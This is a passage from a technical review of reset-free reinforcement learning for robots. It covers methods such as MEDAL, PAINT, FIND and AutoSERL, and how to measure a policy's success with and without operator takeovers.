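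Critics are unreliable in states absent from their training data, so Eysenbach and colleagues normally trained 20 of them for the reset policy and aborted if any estimate fell below the threshold. With a single critic, a robot failed to learn to push a puck to a target and still needed many manual resets. On a small grid, a high threshold made the rule so cautious that the robot stopped exploring.

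A manual reset is the last resort. The program asks for one only if the reset policy has failed a set number of times in a row. Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method in simulation and compared it with resetting after every attempt:

- On the grid, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task.
- On the puck task, the method reached the same reward as standard training with half as many manual resets.
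- When a simulated cheetah learned to run on top of a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many manual resets and reached a much higher reward, because the cheetah spent less time stuck at the bottom.

Allowing the robot more reset attempts before a manual reset further reduces the number of manual resets but can slow learning. With one attempt allowed, the puck task needed 64% fewer manual resets than standard training. With four, it needed only about 14% as many as standard training, but reward fell by up to a quarter. Extra attempts are wasted while the puck is out of reach.

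The aborts work like a safety filter, and the algorithm does not penalize the forward policy for triggering them, so the policy may come to depend on them. Eysenbach and colleagues counted manual resets and measured reward, but did not compare how the trained forward policy performs with and without the aborts.

### Choosing where the next attempt begins

A reset policy that always returns to the same place gives the robot the same narrow practice as manual resets. Zhu and colleagues argue for a wider range of starting states. They also criticize Leave No Trace for assuming that the robot can tell whether a reset has succeeded and that a person will step in when resets keep failing.

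R3L replaces the reset policy with one that seeks out unfamiliar states. The task policy and the novelty-seeking policy take turns, each running for the same fixed number of steps. R3L measures novelty by training a network to predict the output of another network whose random weights never change. The predictions are poor for images unlike those in training, and the size of the error serves as the novelty-seeking policy's reward. That policy therefore pushes the object into positions the robot has rarely seen, and the task policy has to start from there. In simulation, R3L was the only method tested that solved all three hand tasks from camera images. It also worked on a real robotic hand.

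Random novelty may produce starting positions that are far too difficult. VaPRL, from Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, begins near the goal and works backward. It chooses the next starting state by this rule:

minimize the distance from the normal start

subject to: V(state, goal) ≥ threshold

V is the estimated value of trying to reach the goal from that state. Suppose a demonstration of inserting the plug takes 100 steps, and the policy succeeds 90% of the time from step 90, 50% from step 60 and 10% from step 30. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot first moves the plug to its position at step 60, then attempts the insertion from there. As the policy improves, the chosen state moves back toward step 0, the normal start.

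Sharma and colleagues found that VaPRL needed fewer than 20 resets in a training run, 500 to 1,000 times fewer than standard training. The choice of starting state also helped by itself. When the simulator placed the mug directly at the states VaPRL chose, the policy did better than when it started each attempt from the normal start or from random positions.

MEDAL, from Sharma, Ahmad and Finn, returns the robot to any state that resembles the demonstrations. A classifier learns to tell demonstrated states from those the backward policy reaches. Its output, C, is close to 1 for states that look demonstrated and close to 0 for the others. The backward policy's reward is:

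−log(1 − C)

A state with C = 0.9 gives a reward of about 2.3, while one with C = 0.1 gives about 0.1. The demonstrations cover the whole task from start to finish, so the forward policy starts from a mix of easy and difficult states. The operators in RaC also steered their robot back to demonstrated states, but MEDAL's backward policy learns to do so by trial and error.

The table shows how often the final policies succeeded from the normal start. All the methods used a few demonstrations, and all except the one in the first row trained with rare resets.

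| Where attempts begin | Mug | Door | Peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal start, reset after every attempt | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Wherever the last attempt ended | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Normal start, reached by a reset policy | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Unfamiliar states (R3L) | 96% | 54% | 0% |
| States of increasing difficulty (VaPRL) | 98% | 94% | 0% |
| Demonstrated states (MEDAL) | 98% | 100% | 40% |

On the mug and door tasks, a robot that undoes its own work can match or outperform one with frequent resets. The peg task is much harder because the robot can push the peg into places where it is hard to retrieve. MEDAL was the only method to make progress on this task, and it still fell 60 percentage points short of training with resets.

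Learning to reset may also be too hard for a policy that has barely learned its task. Wu and colleagues tried adaptations of Leave No Trace and R3L on SpatialVLA, in which the policy also practiced moving objects back to usable places. Neither helped. The additional tasks were as hard to learn as the original ones, and objects still ended up out of reach while the robot practiced them.

### States the robot cannot undo

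VaPRL assumes that the robot can always return to an earlier state, for example because walls around the table keep objects within reach. Without such walls, the plug can fall to the floor, where the arm cannot reach it. A state is irreversible if no sequence of the robot's actions leads back to the normal starting states. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, list five kinds of irreversible change:

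- An object falls out of reach.
- The robot damages itself, for example by burning out a motor.
- An object lands in a gap between two arms, where neither can reach it.
- Material spills or scatters too widely to collect.
- The robot does things in the wrong order, such as taping a box shut before filling it.

If every step carries the same small risk of entering such a state, the chance that a robot is still free after t steps is:

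(1 − risk)ᵗ

If a robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting stuck at each step, it gets through a 200-step attempt 98% of the time, and a reset then gives it a fresh start. Without resets, its chance of avoiding getting stuck is 37% over 10,000 steps and less than 1% over 50,000. Learning helps only if it lowers the risk quickly. Even if the risk halves every 10,000 steps, the robot has only about a 14% chance of never getting stuck.

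Shaik and Venkataraman simulated a robot arm that moved an object around a table. As they placed the targets closer to the edge, the share of tests that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95% for policies trained without resets, but stayed at zero for policies trained with them. They then added a shelf below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects went over the edge just as often, but none were lost for good. Since the task was otherwise the same, this is strong evidence that irreversibility caused the collapse of the policies trained without resets.

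R3L and Leave No Trace did no better on a simpler navigation task with a region that pulled the robot in. With either method, the robot got trapped in nearly every test at the hardest setting, but never when the pull was weak enough to escape. The comparison is slightly unfair to Leave No Trace, which would normally ask a person for help after repeated failures.

Resets are most useful when the robot can't recover by itself. In CRONOS, success rose right after each scene reset, then declined as objects drifted out of reach. Wu and colleagues added a program that checked the scene between tasks and reset it only if an object had fallen or was out of reach. This raised SpatialVLA's success rate from 14% to 64%. It also worked better than resetting at fixed intervals when both methods were limited to 1,000 resets, so the gain did not come only from resetting more often.

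### Learning when to ask for help

The CRONOS check relies on hand-written rules and a simulator that provides the position of every object. In *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), the robot instead learns to recognize irreversible states. The method, PAINT (Proactive Agent Interventions), trains a classifier to estimate whether the robot can still get back from its current state. It requests a reset when the estimate falls below 0.5, so nobody has to watch the robot until then.

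The person who resets the scene also labels the steps recorded since the last reset as recoverable or stuck. Once the robot is stuck, it stays stuck, so the program uses binary search to find where the label changes. The person judges the middle step, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Labeling 25,000 steps this way takes at most 15 answers.

PAINT also makes irreversible states unattractive. It gives any action that leads to one this value:

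(lowest possible reward − margin) / (1 − γ)

With a lowest reward of 0, a margin of 0.1 and γ = 0.98, PAINT's fixed low value is −5. Without such a value, a careless record of resets can reward the robot for getting stuck. Suppose the plug is in a corner, and the robot needs 60 steps to bring it back to the start. Pushing it off the table takes 10 steps, after which a person puts it back at the start. If the log continues from the fall directly to the start, and V is the value of the start, bringing the plug back is worth 0.98⁶⁰ · V, or about 0.30V, while pushing it off the table is worth 0.98¹⁰ · V, or about 0.82V. The policy would learn to push the plug off the table, which is dependence on rescue in the strict sense. PAINT's fixed value prevents this because it ignores whatever happens after the reset.

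Xie and colleagues tested PAINT on versions of the mug and peg tasks in which the robot could permanently lose the object. PAINT needed 80 resets for the mug and 124 for the peg, about one per 25,000 steps and up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. Its requests for resets became rarer as training went on, so the policy was learning to avoid trouble instead of relying on rescue. MEDAL, PAINT's underlying method, received only 10 resets when run alone but made no real progress on either task, so the benefit of a few more well-timed resets can evidently far outweigh the extra human work.

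PAINT still needed 1,021 labels for the mug task (about 13 per reset) and 2,083 for the peg task (about 17 per reset). The classifier can also mistake a stuck state for a harmless one, especially if that kind of stuck state first appears late in training. The robot then doesn't ask for help and can spend a long time practicing with a peg it can no longer reach.

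## Robots that practice without a person resetting the scene

Most of the evidence on learning without resets comes from simulation. Several groups have left real robots to practice for hours or even days with little help between attempts. The robots' policies improved, but people still had to prepare the workspace and, in most cases, free the robot when it got stuck.

### When one task sets up another

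Gupta, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning*, had a four-fingered hand on a robot arm learn to turn a three-pronged object in its palm. An untrained hand keeps dropping the object, and normally a person would have to put it back. Here the robot learned several tasks at once, and a program chose the next one from the object's position:

- If the object was away from the center of the table, the robot practiced pushing it back. If it had just tried that without success, it moved the object somewhere unfamiliar.
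- If the object was at the center, the robot practiced picking it up.
- If the object was in the hand, the robot practiced turning its palm upward.
- If the palm already faced up, the robot practiced turning the object.

Each task had its own policy, critic and reward. At first the robot mostly pushed the object around the table. As it got better at picking the object up, it had more chances to practice the later steps.

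The policies started without demonstrations. After about 60 hours of training, the robot turned the object successfully about 70% of the time. On the task of fitting a pipe into a hose attachment on a wall, the success rate was just over 60% after about 25 hours. Gupta and colleagues report no human interventions during either run. The 70% may overstate the skill, because they define success in one place by the object's rotation and in another as holding it in the upturned palm, which is easier.

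### Doing and undoing a task with cloth

*Self-Improving Robots* (Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) introduced MEDAL++, which brought MEDAL's pair of forward and backward policies to a real robot arm with cameras. A person first recorded 50 demonstrations of doing each task and 50 of undoing it. The two policies then took turns of 200 steps each. A classifier trained to recognize the final images of the demonstrations provided the reward, so nobody had to score the attempts.

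The robot practiced for 10 to 30 hours per task. The table compares the best policy from this practice with the best one that only copied the demonstrations, over 50 trials each.

| Task | Copying only | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cube from demonstrated positions | 85% | 100% |
| Grasp a cube from new positions | 8% | 82% |
| Hang a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
| Cover a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
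| Insert a soft peg | 4% | 52% |

A person reset the scene during the first half hour to make the early data more varied, and about once an hour after that. At 3.5 steps per second, the robot needed 24 hours to collect about 300,000 steps. That is enough time for 750 forward attempts, or roughly 31 attempts per reset. Sharma and colleagues found that the robot could get stuck in a situation it was physically able to leave, because it didn't explore enough to find the way out, so some of these resets did not involve irreversible states.

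### Help from people online

People can also do part of the work remotely. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) describes GEAR, a system in which people on a crowdsourcing site compare two situations and pick the one closer to the goal. A network learns from their answers to estimate the distance to the goal. The robot then heads for an earlier situation that seems close to the goal and within reach, and explores from there. Once it reaches the goal, it practices the way back.

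In experiments by Balsells and colleagues, a wheeled robot learned to cross a furnished room in 8 hours with 453 answers from 40 people. A robot arm learned to push an object across a table in one hour with 200 answers from 22 people. Both robots started with about ten demonstrations. Their success rates rose during training but are reported only as curves. In the pushing task, someone also had to nudge the object out of a corner about every 30 minutes.

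Twelve questions took about 2 minutes to answer, so people spent about 75 minutes answering questions for the room and 33 minutes for the table. The pushing task therefore needed more than half an hour of human attention per hour of practice, although people with no robotics training could provide most of it.

### The cost of success checks and resets

*So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of practice saves work when the robot learns by imitation. A policy learned from demonstrations, practiced alone, and was then retrained on the demonstrations and its own successful attempts. The study included more than 10,000 real-world evaluations and over 100 hours of autonomous practice.

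The researchers wanted a useful task, such as folding laundry, but had to keep simplifying it. They first tried folding a single sock. After 250 demonstrations the policy succeeded about 30% of the time, and a classifier trained on roughly 900 labeled examples misjudged about 15% of outcomes. If the classifier misjudges successes and failures at the same rate, 29% of the attempts it accepts as successes are really failures, and the policy would learn to imitate those failures.

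Hanging an oven mitt on a hook was easier to check, because a program only had to look for the mitt's color at the hook. But the success rate of an unchanged policy fell over several hundred attempts in a day, then recovered after the mitt was left unused for several hours. The researchers suspect that constant handling had deformed it. About once in 100 attempts, the mitt also got stuck under the hook or fell out of reach, so the researchers tied it to the robot with a string that let the robot pull it back. The shelf in Shaik and Venkataraman's simulation served the same purpose by keeping fallen objects within the arm's reach.

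The main experiments used two tasks with rigid objects, hanging a roll of tape and putting a plastic nut on a peg, along with five simulated tasks. The table gives the success rates on the real robot and lists the amounts of data for the tape first, then for the nut.

| Training data | Tape | Nut |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or 50 demonstrations | 44% | 44% |
| The same, plus 40 or 100 of the robot's own successes | 55% | 58% |
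| The same, plus 320 or 250 of the robot's own successes | 46% | 64% |
| 50 or 100 demonstrations, no practice | 80% | 53% |

On the tape task, 30 more demonstrations added 36 percentage points, while 320 of the robot's own successes added 2. On the nut task, however, practice helped more than 50 extra demonstrations did. Across all the tasks, practice typically added around 10 points, and extra demonstrations usually added more. A second round of practice did not improve results further on either real task.

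The policies behind these results learned one task at a time, without large-scale pretraining and, in most cases, only from successes. Mirchandani and colleagues point out that a robot with several tasks could learn to reset the scene as part of its practice, and that pretraining might also change the outcome.

### Finding a task that fits the scene

*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) argues that restoring an arbitrary scene can be harder than the task itself. In the paper's system, FIND, the robot therefore looks for something else to practice. FIND has several tasks, a pretrained policy and a way to learn from failures.

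On the table are a drawer, a bowl, two cubes, and a mug with a stand to hang it on. The robot has eight tasks in four pairs that undo each other, such as opening and closing the drawer. Practice runs in a loop:

1. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, looks at the scene and identifies the tasks that are currently possible.
2. A program picks one of them at random, favoring tasks with low recent success.
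3. The robot attempts the task. Its VLA stays fixed, while a small network learns corrections to the VLA's actions. The robot applies a correction only if a critic predicts that it will help.
4. The vision-language model compares images from before and after the attempt and judges whether it succeeded.
5. The verdict becomes the reward and updates the success record for that task.

In the second step, each possible task gets this weight:

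max(ε, 1 − success rate over the last 20 attempts)

The small constant ε keeps the robot practicing tasks it has already mastered, which reveals any drop in performance. If the robot succeeds at opening the drawer 80% of the time and at stacking the cubes 40% of the time, the weights are 0.2 and 0.6, so it chooses stacking 75% of the time when both tasks are possible.

Practice raised the average success rate from 55% to 71.9% over five training runs. People judged 800 test attempts for each figure, so the improvement is well established. The policy improved much less without the preference for weak tasks, or without the check on corrections.

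In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, and a person had to restore the scene 30 times. In 21 cases an object had landed in an awkward position, in 7 the objects were hard to separate, and in 2 an object was out of reach. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

At 20 seconds per reset, 30 resets take 10 minutes, while resetting after every attempt would take about two and a half hours. But the person has to stay nearby, because the robot needed help every 12 minutes on average. If someone checked only once an hour and the robot got stuck at random at the same rate, it would practice for about 12 minutes of each hour.

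### Corrections from a single demonstration

AutoSERL, from July 2026, automates the takeovers instead of the resets. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, record one demonstration and mark two points on it. One is a safe position to return to, and the other is where the robot makes stable contact with the target object. During training, three rules replace the operator:

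- A short section of the demonstration moves forward in step with the attempt. If the arm is more than 2 centimeters from the nearest point in that section, the program steers it there, unless that would mean going backward.
- If the arm makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the target object, the program moves it back to the safe position and replays the demonstration from there to the point of contact.
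- After the first successful attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the program stops intervening for the rest of training.

Liu and colleagues switched off all interventions for the final tests. AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 trials on each of six tasks, after 8 to 45 minutes of training. The same learning program, trained with 20 demonstrations and no interventions, failed every trial on four tasks and reached at most 40% on the other two. HIL-SERL, which uses a human operator, also reached 100% on every task. It was faster than AutoSERL on one task, equally fast on two and slower on three. The AutoSERL policies worked without automatic interventions, but they started from nearly the same position each time.

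The third rule matters for dependence because, when the program kept intervening throughout training on a drawer-opening task, success peaked after about 19,500 steps and then fell. Liu and colleagues suggest that the policy came to rely on the corrections, or that the program misclassified small, careful movements as being stuck and kept interrupting them. They did not test the two explanations separately, so the result only hints that a real robot's policy became dependent on the corrections.

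The policy did worse with the steering but without the replay than with no interventions, possibly because the steering led the arm into positions where it was about to get stuck.

AutoSERL still needs a person to label every attempt as a success or failure, and Liu and colleagues do not say who resets the scene. The robot already holds the plug or hanger when an attempt begins, so there is less to put back than in FIND's workspace. Someone or something still has to close the drawer again, though.

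### Other ways to automate the reset

In Robot-Trains-Robot, a 2025 system, a second robot teaches a humanoid. According to Fang and colleagues, the teacher protects the humanoid during attempts, provides rewards, handles resets automatically and sets a training schedule. The AutoSERL paper objects that systems of this kind often need special hardware and complicated coordination between robots. A second robot can also take over a person's work without changing what the first robot learns. If the teacher sets the humanoid upright after every fall, the humanoid gets no more practice at standing up than if a person did it.

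*RADAR* (2026) uses a vision-language model to plan each task together with its reverse. For longer tasks, the robot undoes the steps in reverse order. If it has put a cube in a drawer and closed the drawer, it opens the drawer before taking the cube out.

*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that planning each reset from the current scene can handle unexpected situations, while running reset code written in advance uses fewer resources. With either approach, an unnoticed reset failure can cause the next attempt to be mislabeled in the data. For example, if the cube is still in the bowl when the robot starts to practice putting it there, a check of only the final image would count the attempt as a success even if the robot did nothing. FIND helps catch such errors by comparing images from before and after an attempt.

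### The human work that remained

*Physical AI* (2026), another survey, concludes that autonomous practice shifts some of the work from steering the robot to setting up the system, assessing attempts and controlling risks. The systems tested on hardware fit this description.

| System | Source of the success signal | Help with a stuck scene | Prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Handwritten rewards and motion capture | None reported | Rules for choosing tasks, scripted arm movement for picking up |
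| MEDAL++ | Learned classifier | A person, about once an hour | 100 demonstrations per task |
| GEAR, pushing task | Remote workers | A nudge about every 30 minutes | About 10 demonstrations, a calibrated camera |
| FIND | Vision-language model | A person, 30 times in 6 hours | 400 demonstrations, a task list, rules for when each task is possible |
| AutoSERL | A person | Not stated | 1 demonstration with two marked points |

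FIND, the newest system in the table, needed a person for stuck scenes more often than the older ones. Its workspace holds more objects that can get in each other's way, so this doesn't mean the technology has gotten worse. It does show that having a vision-language model choose the next task doesn't help much when the policy can't carry out any of the options.

### Whether the 2024 conclusions still hold

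Checking for success has become much easier. FIND tested five vision-language models on 100 pairs of images, and the models judged between 95% and 100% of them correctly without special training. A cube in a bowl is easier to judge than a folded sock, so part of the improvement over the sock classifier comes from the choice of task.

Resets remain a problem. FIND uses only rigid objects, and each of its tasks is paired with another that undoes it. Mirchandani and colleagues had already concluded that autonomous practice was realistic for such simple tasks. They also warned that a reset that fails even 1% of the time requires significant supervision, and FIND's robot needed help in 6.6% of its attempts. MEDAL++ went beyond rigid objects by learning two cloth tasks, but it still needed occasional resets.

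FIND's gain of 16.9 percentage points is larger than the typical gain in the 2024 study, but its developers did not compare practice with additional demonstrations. Someone who spent the six hours recording one demonstration per minute would add 360 to the original 400. Someone on call has most of that time free for other work, so practice may still take less human effort. None of these later results contradicts the finding that more demonstrations are often the better use of human effort.

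### Better recovery or less labor

Practice without resets could make a policy better at recovering, because the robot has to continue from whatever state it leaves the scene in. The behavior of the MEDAL++ policy fits this idea. It learned to grasp the cloth again after a miss and to keep trying to insert the peg until it went in, while the policy that only copied demonstrations tended to continue as if nothing had gone wrong. But the MEDAL++ policy also had many more hours of experience and learned from a reward. A policy trained the same way with frequent human resets might have learned to retry too, but the researchers did not train one on the real robot.

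The simulator-trained policies in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* also retried failed movements on real robots, although they had trained with resets throughout. Autonomous practice can narrow what a policy does. In the 2024 study, the robot's successful attempts clustered around the middle of the starting area and followed more uniform paths than the human demonstrations, and retraining on those successes reinforced the pattern. When the robot practiced from positions outside the usual starting area, retraining on its successes there improved the tape policy both inside and outside that area.

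The evidence of useful recovery skills is clearest for the robot hand that Gupta and colleagues trained, because one of the tasks it practiced was picking up a dropped object. To use those skills without a person's help, it would still need the program that selects the right policy and the motion-capture system that tracks the object.

FIND mostly saves labor in the situations that matter most for recovery. Its developers attribute the stuck scenes to unusual mug positions and tightly packed cubes that the training data barely covered, and a person cleared each scene by hand. In 28 of the 30 cases, the object was still within the robot's reach. If the person had steered the arm to free the object where possible, as RaC's operators do, the robot would have gained an example of the recovery it lacked.

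## Measuring a policy with and without its operator

Supervised attempts can only narrow down how well a policy would do alone, and every measure of its performance leaves something out.

| Measure | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted success rate | Successes with takeovers allowed, divided by attempts | How many failures the operator prevented |
| Unaided success rate | Successes with takeovers ruled out, divided by attempts | Help between attempts, such as resets |
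| Takeovers per attempt | Takeovers divided by attempts | How long they lasted and whether the robot needed them |
| Intervention rate | Steps under operator control, divided by all steps | How many takeovers there were and whether the robot needed them |
| Time between takeovers | Time under policy control, divided by takeovers | The robot's speed and the operator's patience |
| Neglect tolerance | How long a person can ignore the robot before its performance drops below a set level | Whether the robot would recover by itself after that |

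### One hundred supervised attempts

Suppose a trained policy makes 100 supervised attempts to insert a plug. The operator leaves 70 of them alone, and 66 of those succeed. The operator takes over in the other 30, and 29 of those succeed. The assisted success rate is therefore 95%.

Nobody knows how the 30 attempts with takeovers would have ended without the operator, so the unaided success rate could be anywhere from 66%, if all of them would have failed, to 96%, if all would have succeeded. If 12 of the takeovers were needless, meaning the policy would have finished the task anyway, the rate is 78%.

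Leaving out the 30 attempts in which an operator stepped in doesn't solve the problem. The policy succeeded in 66 of the other 70, or 94%, but operators step in when an attempt is going badly, so those 70 are mostly the easy ones.

The gap can be much wider than in this example. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes flight policies trained through DAgger. Their success rate with a supervisor rose from 73.6% after the first round of training to 94.0% after the third, but without the supervisor they succeeded in only 11.1% to 21.1% of test missions. When the first- and second-round policies flew the same 180 missions alone, the first-round policy succeeded in 29 that the second-round policy failed, and the reverse happened in 14. If the two were equally good, a difference this large would occur about 3% of the time. Unaided success was, if anything, falling as supervised success rose.

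### Estimating what would have happened

Simulation can sometimes estimate what would have happened without a takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes doing this for self-driving cars with a trained person at the wheel. After each takeover, a simulator ran the car's own software from the moment the person stepped in. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user, a second model estimated how that road user would have braked or swerved.

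In more than 99.9% of takeovers, the simulated car touched nothing. Still, over 6.1 million miles, the cars had 18 real contacts, and the simulations added 29 that the drivers had probably prevented. Schwall and colleagues call simulated results like these informative but not definitive, because they depend on a model of human reactions. The simulations also cover only a few seconds. A plug that keeps scraping against a socket for 20 seconds would be harder to simulate, because small errors in friction and position add up.

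If the rescuer is a program, researchers can run every attempt twice. *Body and Soul* (2026) tested a vision-language model that supervises a robot policy and can reword its instruction or take control. In 200 scenes, the outcomes with and without this supervisor were:

| | Policy alone succeeded | Policy alone failed |
|---|---|---|
| With supervisor, succeeded | 104 | 37 |
| With supervisor, failed | 11 | 48 |

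The supervisor raised the success rate from 57.5% to 70.5%. It turned 37 of the policy's 85 failures into successes, but it also caused failures in 11 of the 115 scenes that the policy completed alone.

Some of the 37 gains may be luck, because a policy can fail once and succeed the next time from the same start. The study therefore checked whether the policy stalled on a step, the supervisor then addressed that step, and the robot then completed it. Of the 27 gains that involved a new instruction or a takeover, 23 fit this pattern. In three others, the supervisor took over before the policy had stalled. A person reviewing recordings of takeovers could apply the same check, although it can't show that the policy would have stayed stuck without help.

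### Running the policy unattended

The direct test is to run the policy without help. Suppose it makes 50 unattended trials and succeeds in 36, or 72%. The Wilson interval gives a range of success rates that fit this result:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.72 and n = 50, the interval runs from 58% to 83%. This interval is wide but lies well below the assisted rate of 95%. If the true rate is 72%, the policy alone would have completed about 6 of the 30 attempts in which the operator took over and failed the other 24.

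*Physical AI* points out that even after 20 successes in 20 trials, the true success rate could be as low as 83.2%. When the success rate is near 50%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes almost 100 trials.

Reporting a policy's success rate both with and without operator help shows how much the operator adds. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), which presents a method in which the robot decides when to ask for help, tested each trained policy both alone and with takeovers allowed. On a simulated peg-insertion task, the method reached a 100% success rate with takeovers, so only the unaided rate could show how much the policy still had to improve.

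### Two robots with the same intervention rate

Intervention rates are easy to calculate from a training log, but they are a poor measure of unaided success. Suppose two robots each make 100 attempts of 200 steps, at ten steps per second. Every attempt without a takeover succeeds, and every takeover prevents a failure.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a takeover | 20 | 80 |
| Length of each takeover | 100 steps | 25 steps |
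| Intervention rate | 10% | 10% |
| Average time between takeovers | 90 seconds | 22.5 seconds |
| Unaided success rate | 80% | 20% |

Robot A rarely gets into trouble, but its operator takes a long time to fix it. Robot B gets into trouble in most attempts but needs only a nudge each time. The number of takeovers per attempt distinguishes the two robots only because every takeover was necessary. If half of robot B's takeovers were unnecessary, its unaided success rate would be 60% and none of the other figures in the table would change.

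The length of a takeover also depends on the operator. *AutoIntervene* (2026) notes that when an operator chooses when to hand back control, the takeover can continue into states the policy already handles. The study's program returns control once the robot's state and the policy's next action resemble the demonstrations again. This makes takeover lengths more comparable, but it does not show whether the takeover was necessary.

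The formula for the intervention rate can vary. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) calculates the share of intervention steps in each attempt, including steps in which the robot stops or asks for help, and averages these shares over attempts. This gives long rescues less weight than they would have in the share of all steps. For example, if one attempt lasts 100 steps without a takeover and another lasts 300 steps with the operator in control for 150, the average is 25%, but the operator controlled 37.5% of all steps.

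California no longer monitors self-driving cars with a count of this kind, in which manufacturers reported every time a car left autonomous mode. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says these reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Under new rules, which Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026) dates to April 28, 2026, manufacturers report takeovers by a test driver after a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. This removes many needless takeovers from the count, but it may also remove cases in which working software was about to make a mistake.

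### How long a person can ignore the robot

Research on human-robot interaction offers another approach, which starts from the person's attention. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect tolerance as the time a user can ignore a robot before its effectiveness drops below an acceptable level. They combine it with the effort of each interaction, which in the simplest case is the time it takes:

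attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect tolerance)

fan-out = 1 / attention demand

Fan-out estimates how many robots one person can run at once. If the time between takeovers stands in for neglect tolerance, robot A has an attention demand of 10 / (10 + 90) and robot B of 2.5 / (2.5 + 22.5). Both equal 10%, which gives a fan-out of ten. But with ten copies of robot B, the person would face a new problem every 2.5 seconds and have no time to work out what had gone wrong. Olsen and Goodrich warn that most of the effort is mental, and that it grows with the number of robots.

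One way to measure neglect tolerance is to give the robot a random start and goal and time how long it keeps making progress without help. Another is to time the gaps between instructions in normal use. Only the first tests the robot alone, because in normal use a user who distrusts the robot steps in sooner. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*, measured neglect tolerance with a secondary task, which gives the user something else to do while the robot works.

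A slower robot can have a higher neglect tolerance without being more capable, because at half speed it takes twice as long to reach the obstacle that stops it. The measure also leaves out what happens after the robot gets stuck. A robot that jams a plug after six seconds has a neglect tolerance of six seconds whether it frees the plug by itself six seconds later or stays stuck until someone helps.

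*Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, considers neglect tolerance useful only as an overall measure of autonomy, because it combines the effects of task difficulty, the robot, the controls and the user. It also suggests that if a robot meant to work alone completes its task but a person has to intervene 20% of the time, the robot is 80% effective. A stricter version of this rule counts every attempt with a takeover as a failure. In the example with 100 attempts, this gives 66%, which is the lowest possible unaided success rate for those attempts and the safest figure to quote if nobody has run the policy alone.

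### Rules for an unattended test

A person usually has to be nearby during a test, if only to prevent damage. Their role should be set before the first trial. They can press an emergency stop but not correct the robot, and every stop counts as a failure. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), which tests the language model GPT-6 Astra on robot tasks, counts protective stops this way. This rule can make a policy look slightly worse than it is, so the results should report the number of stops. If 4 of the 50 unattended trials ended in a stop, the success rate had those trials continued would be between 72% and 80%.

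The rule for ending a trial should also be fixed in advance. Otherwise an evaluator can give a promising attempt extra time or discard one that started badly. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) used a good set of rules for a robot arm that moves a chess king:

- Every policy faces the same 25 moves.
- A trial fails after 60 seconds of control time.
- The evaluator only resets the king and grades how far the robot got, from never touching the king to placing it entirely inside the target square.
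- A failed trial always counts. The evaluator repeats a trial only for a setup fault, such as a king on the wrong square.

These rules also specify that a person resets the scene. A report should state who resets what, how often, and whether the robot ever has to continue from the state it left the scene in.

The policy's inputs should not reveal whether an operator is ready to help. In the box-folding project described earlier, the policy picked up on whether there was a cage around the robot. A policy could just as easily pick up on a hand at the edge of the camera image or a signal that the remote controller is connected. It might then behave differently in the test for reasons unrelated to its skill. Keeping these inputs the same in training and testing, or removing them, avoids the problem. Automatic helpers must also be off. When Ge and colleagues tested EgoRecovery's policies from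 staged failures, they gave the policies only the robot's own observations, with no outside failure detector and no label indicating that recovery was necessary.

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed general advice in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*. They recommend defining success in writing before testing begins, because observers can disagree about the same trial. In their own laboratory, three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on the table, and two called the trial a failure while one called it a success.

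They also recommend matching the starting positions of objects by laying a reference image over the camera view. One of their shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After someone reorganized the laboratory, it succeeded in none of 8 trials from the same starting positions. If they had tested the policy with its operator before the move and alone after it, the drop would have looked like dependence on the operator. To prevent such errors, they alternate between policies within one session and don't tell the evaluator which one is running. An evaluator comparing a policy with and without its operator can't be blind during the trial, but a second person can grade recordings of how each trial ended.

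The evaluator should not be the person who recorded the demonstrations, because that person knows how to arrange the scene so the robot succeeds. Results should include the number of trials as well as the percentage. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) found that only 70 of 113 papers on robot hands did this.

Descriptions of failures are especially useful for studying dependence. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies for putting an energy bar on a tray, which succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 trials. The first mostly failed to grasp the bar or dropped it. The second picked it up every time but sometimes moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. This difference can't be seen from success rates alone, and neither can a policy's tendency to steer toward situations in which an operator used to help.

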